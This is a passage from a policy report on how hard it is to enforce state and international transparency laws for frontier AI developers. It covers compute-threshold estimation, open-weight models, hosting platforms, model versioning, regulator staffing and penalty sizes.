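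Some AI companies have asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, after asking California to broaden SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. A national rule would benefit both companies commercially because it would also bind their competitors and might spare the two companies further state laws. It may still be a good idea, but their commercial interest is a reason to check whether a particular federal bill requires more than the states already do, as the FRONTIER Act mostly does.

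Trade associations put more weight on uniformity. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the December panel that preemption was "not really an objective" for its own sake and that the goal was a harmonized national approach. His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the association assumes would follow preemption. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, and requirements that the largest developers publish a few reports probably account for little of it.

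In June, 203 state lawmakers from both parties, representing 42 states, signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Fiefia, who signed the letter, wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep authority over subjects such as children's safety and fraud. He has since won a seat in the Utah Senate, and in 2027 he plans to reintroduce his bill on safety plans.

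## Why these laws are hard to enforce

Unless Congress overrides the state laws, the largest American developers will soon answer to three state attorneys general as well as the European Commission. These enforcers all depend on information that developers hold. The table compares the laws enacted so far, including the two that take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Who is covered | Public or confidential | Outside check | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
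|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly public | None required | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| AB 2013 (California) | Offering a generative AI system to Californians | Its developer, whatever the size | Public | None required | Attorney General, through the Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation |
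| RAISE Act (New York) | As in SB 53; large developers must register first | As in SB 53 | Mostly public | None required | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in New York | As in SB 53 | Mostly public | Annual audit of large developers from 2028 | Attorney General | As in New York |
| AI Act (EU) | Placing a model on the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Mostly confidential; training summary public | The Commission may test a model | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
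| Interim Measures (China) | Launching a public service that could influence opinion | Providers of generative AI services | Mostly confidential | Officials test the service before launch | Cyberspace Administration and local offices | Suspension of the service, unless another law sets a penalty |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | None at release; duties last for the system's life | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet further conditions | Confidential | None required | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

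China is the only country where officials routinely test a service before launch. Elsewhere, the developer decides whether the law applies and writes the document, and an official may review it later.

### Knowing which models a law covers

Outsiders can see that a company has released a model, but not how much computing power went into training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined three jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that all three rely on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. These figures may also be rough, because companies don't necessarily track the exact amount, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

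Many of the outside estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of over 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the first method is to multiply the two together and then by the usual factor of 6.

The second method starts from the hardware. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed that chips reach in practice, which is usually 30 to 50 percent. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training an early image model took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed share of 30 percent, the total is

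2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 operations

When a developer discloses neither, Epoch estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows, then uses that curve to find the new model's probable compute.

Epoch AI tried this third method on models whose training compute was known, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. An official who relied on that estimate would have wrongly presumed that the model posed systemic risk under the AI Act. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

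Epoch also grades its estimates by confidence. It expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3 of its most confident estimates 90% of the time, but only within a factor of 31 of its speculative ones. It puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it can't tell whether the model exceeds SB 53's threshold. It listed 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and couldn't confidently rule out another 22.

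Satellite images help less than one might hope. Epoch AI used them, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. Combining the low figures with 30 percent use, and the high figures with 50 percent, gives

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

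100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 7.1 × 10^26 operations

The first total is just below SB 53's threshold and the second is seven times above it.

This matters mainly for a newcomer or a foreign laboratory that publishes nothing, because the Attorney General would first have to prove that SB 53 applied to it. It matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which accept that the law covers them. There will be more companies to check as the number of large models grows. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

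### Capable models below the threshold

Even an accurate count of the computing power used in training can miss a powerful model. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it at coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems. Epoch roughly estimates that this later training lets a developer cut the computing power used in initial training by a factor of ten without losing performance.

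A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. SB 53 doesn't settle whether the compute used to train the large model then counts towards the small model's total. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's threshold, even though US government testing had raised concerns about them. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

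A developer could avoid publishing a report by understating how much computing it used. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests, it could attribute some of its computing to other models, or claim that much of it was wasted. Brookings relays a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold of 10^26 operations, but that would sacrifice more performance, so it seems unlikely for a company trying to build the best model.

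A legislature could make accounting tricks harder by requiring any developer near a threshold to file its calculation and the hardware records behind it. Officials could compare those records with the developer's cloud bills. But this would do nothing about small, capable models, so officials also need a second test based on what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that can't govern what happens after training. The AI Act already works partly this way, because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk.

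Another option is a threshold that moves with the industry and covers, say, every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models. That would suit a small regulator, but developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the law applied to them, because that would depend on their rivals' secret training runs.

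### Foreign developers

If a developer in Hangzhou ignored SB 53, California's Attorney General might win a judgment but find that the developer has no assets in the United States to collect from. Courts in other countries generally won't enforce the penalty. The EU and South Korea require many foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but a company determined to ignore the law won't appoint one.

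The threat of losing access to the market is more useful. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and China can block a foreign service. In practice, these orders work through local businesses with assets and reputations to protect, such as app stores and cloud providers. An American law could similarly forbid those businesses from offering a covered model until its developer publishes the required documents. That rule would apply to a foreign chatbot in an app store, but not to a model that people have already downloaded.

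### Open-weight models

Anyone can copy or retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, an August 2026 position paper by Chae, Kim and colleagues, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 99.6 percent had a model card and 75.2 percent had fields the researchers classed as safety-specific, but only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

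The safety results may well be too generous, because much of the analysis relied on counting keywords. A card counted as discussing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers if it contained any word beginning with "capabilit", as most descriptions of a model would. By this measure, 256 of the 500 models qualified. Chae and colleagues also found that many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone had tested the model. Few developers disclosed whether they had trained their model on another model's output, so users couldn't tell where its safety behaviour came from.

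According to the research, SB 53 misses most open-weight models because the few models known or expected to exceed 10^26 operations are closed. This is true of both the short transparency report and the framework for large developers. AB 2013 and the AI Act cover smaller open-weight models, but AB 2013 requires only a summary of training data, and the AI Act exempts many of these models from the technical file.

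Extending SB 53 to smaller models wouldn't solve every enforcement problem. The law's transparency report includes a list of restrictions on use, but 61.4 percent of the 500 models have permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad to allow restrictions on use. A developer could therefore publish a list of prohibited uses that it can't legally enforce.

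One proposal is a standard "safety card" that records which models influenced the new one, how the developer trained it to refuse requests, and what happened when testers tried to misuse it. Anyone who retrains the model would have to update the card and test again. The information is useful, but the template has eight main sections and dozens of questions, so a hobbyist would probably copy the old answers. A law could require small developers to report only the name of the original model, what they changed, and whether they repeated the safety tests.

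### Whether hosting platforms could check for documentation

Regulators can't contact everyone who retrains a model, but most of these people share their models on a few platforms. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms verify documentation voluntarily and remove or hide models that people repeatedly misuse. A law could go further and require platforms to reject models uploaded without documentation.

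A check that merely looked for a model card would achieve almost nothing, since 498 of the top 500 models already have one. Software could instead look for particular entries, such as a licence, the original model and a range for training compute. It could also partly verify the last of these, because the uploaded files reveal the number of parameters. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token crosses SB 53's threshold at about

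10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or 17 trillion. The platform couldn't see how many tokens the developer had used, but it could ask the owner of such a large model for the figure and refer an implausible answer to the authorities.

Platforms shouldn't have to decide whether a model card's safety section is true or adequate. Hugging Face has millions of cards, and platforms working at that scale would either approve everything or delete whatever looked risky. Checking a registration number is much easier, and officials in Shanghai have already had large platforms remove products that had no filing. New York plans to publish a list of registered developers, which platforms could check in the same way for the largest models. Some people would avoid the check by moving their files to a foreign site or sharing them directly, but they would lose much of their audience.

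### Judging a finished document

A document can contain every required heading and still give readers little useful information. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices seldom help the people they are meant for. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards have more expert readers. They are right, but expertise doesn't help much when a summary omits the test scores. The most practical remedy is a rule that lists the figures a developer must publish for each dangerous-capability test and requires an auditor to check them against the company's records.

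A card can also describe a model that customers no longer use. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI attaches a code to its responses that is meant to identify the configuration behind them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of this code, collected over two months for six model names. None of the names led to a stable configuration, not even the dated versions, which customers choose because they want a fixed model. A new code doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, because it may reflect a server update, but an outsider can't tell which kind of change it was.

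Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two remedies. The developer's servers could produce a cryptographic proof of what they are running, or outsiders could regularly put the same questions to the model and compare its answers. The second option doesn't need the developer's help, but a dishonest company that guessed the questions could train a new model to answer them as the old one did. The first would be more useful to a regulator, since a law can compel the company to cooperate. In the meantime, a model card could at least identify the exact version that the developer tested and include a dated list of later changes.

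### Staff and expertise

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. The European AI Office had 40 safety staff when its new powers took effect. At that staffing level, it would have about four models per person, and it would also have to deal with incident reports, complaints and companies' lawyers.

California hasn't published comparable numbers. Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to Jenner & Block, but they won't be able to spend all their time on model documentation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) lists the office's other work on AI, including an investigation into sexual images made with Grok, new laws on children's chatbots and talking toys, and resistance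 to federal preemption. The office also asks the public for tips about cybersecurity incidents, which makes sense because it can't monitor every developer itself.

Money could affect the state's willingness to act as well as its ability. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that AI-related companies had brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That gives the state a reason to be lenient with both companies. Bonta has still sued OpenAI, although that case doesn't appear to rely on SB 53.

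New York handles the shortage of staff best, because it makes large developers pay for their own supervision. California could do the same, but it would still have to compete with developers for people who understand the tests. It would probably need to hire outside specialists for individual cases.

### Whether the penalties deter anyone

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. SB 53's maximum for one violation and the AI Act's maximum fine would be

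$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005 percent of revenue

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The European figure is 600 times higher, which would matter even to a company of this size, but it is a maximum.

One mistake can count as several violations. SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, making a false statement and departing from its own framework. An untrue system card could conceivably do all three. If the company repeated the error for five models, the maximum would be

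3 × 5 × $1 million = $15 million

which is still only 0.075 percent of revenue. The total would grow much faster if a court counted each day separately. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication to a customer, so even $2,500 per violation can add up to a serious sum.

A legislature that wanted larger penalties could count each day of a violation separately, as the FRONTIER Act would, or base the maximum on computing costs, as SB 1047 did, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first offence at 10 percent, which would have been about $50 million for such a model, but the penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

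Losing customers' trust could hurt a company more than any of the state penalties. If the company with $20 billion in sales lost 1 percent of them because businesses no longer trusted its safety claims, it would lose $200 million a year. Business customers may care about such claims, since the best scores in the Stanford transparency index went to companies that sell mainly to businesses. People who download free models apparently don't, as Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance.

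Developers also risk private lawsuits. SB 53 leaves other legal rights in place, so an investor or customer who relied on a false system card might have a claim under older laws. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 1,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, but that comparison overstates the risk because copyright law sets damages for each work copied. Someone suing over a poor system card would have to prove that the document caused a loss, which is difficult when few people read it.

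### Whether the legal minimum becomes the norm

Developers published model cards before any law required them, and a law could lead them to publish less. Once a statute lists what a card must contain, a company's lawyers can question publishing anything else, because the Attorney General could call any extra statement about catastrophic risk misleading. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn of a related danger, that compulsory information can crowd out more useful information. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require it.

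Some behaviour fits this prediction. OpenAI publishes a separate training-data summary for a single model in Europe, where the law requires more, but not in California. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved their legally binding commitments into new documents, separate from their older, broader policies. These examples show companies fitting their documents closely to legal requirements, but they don't show that either company withdrew information it used to publish.

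Other evidence suggests that SB 53 has not led companies to disclose less. Anthropic's system cards for the models it released in 2026 contain far more than SB 53's eleven items. The average score in the Stanford index fell between 2024 and 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Several companies have weakened their safety commitments since then, but competition alone could explain that.

No published study seems to have compared system cards from before and after January 2026. A good study would follow the same companies and check whether they had cut topics that SB 53 doesn't mention, such as performance for different groups of people, more than topics it lists. It would also need to compare them with companies the law doesn't cover, since the whole industry might be growing more secretive.

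If the effect is real, a state could raise the minimum requirements as practice improves. California's annual review of SB 53 covers only the definitions of who must comply, so the legislature would have to amend the list of required contents. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and could require what the most open developers already publish.
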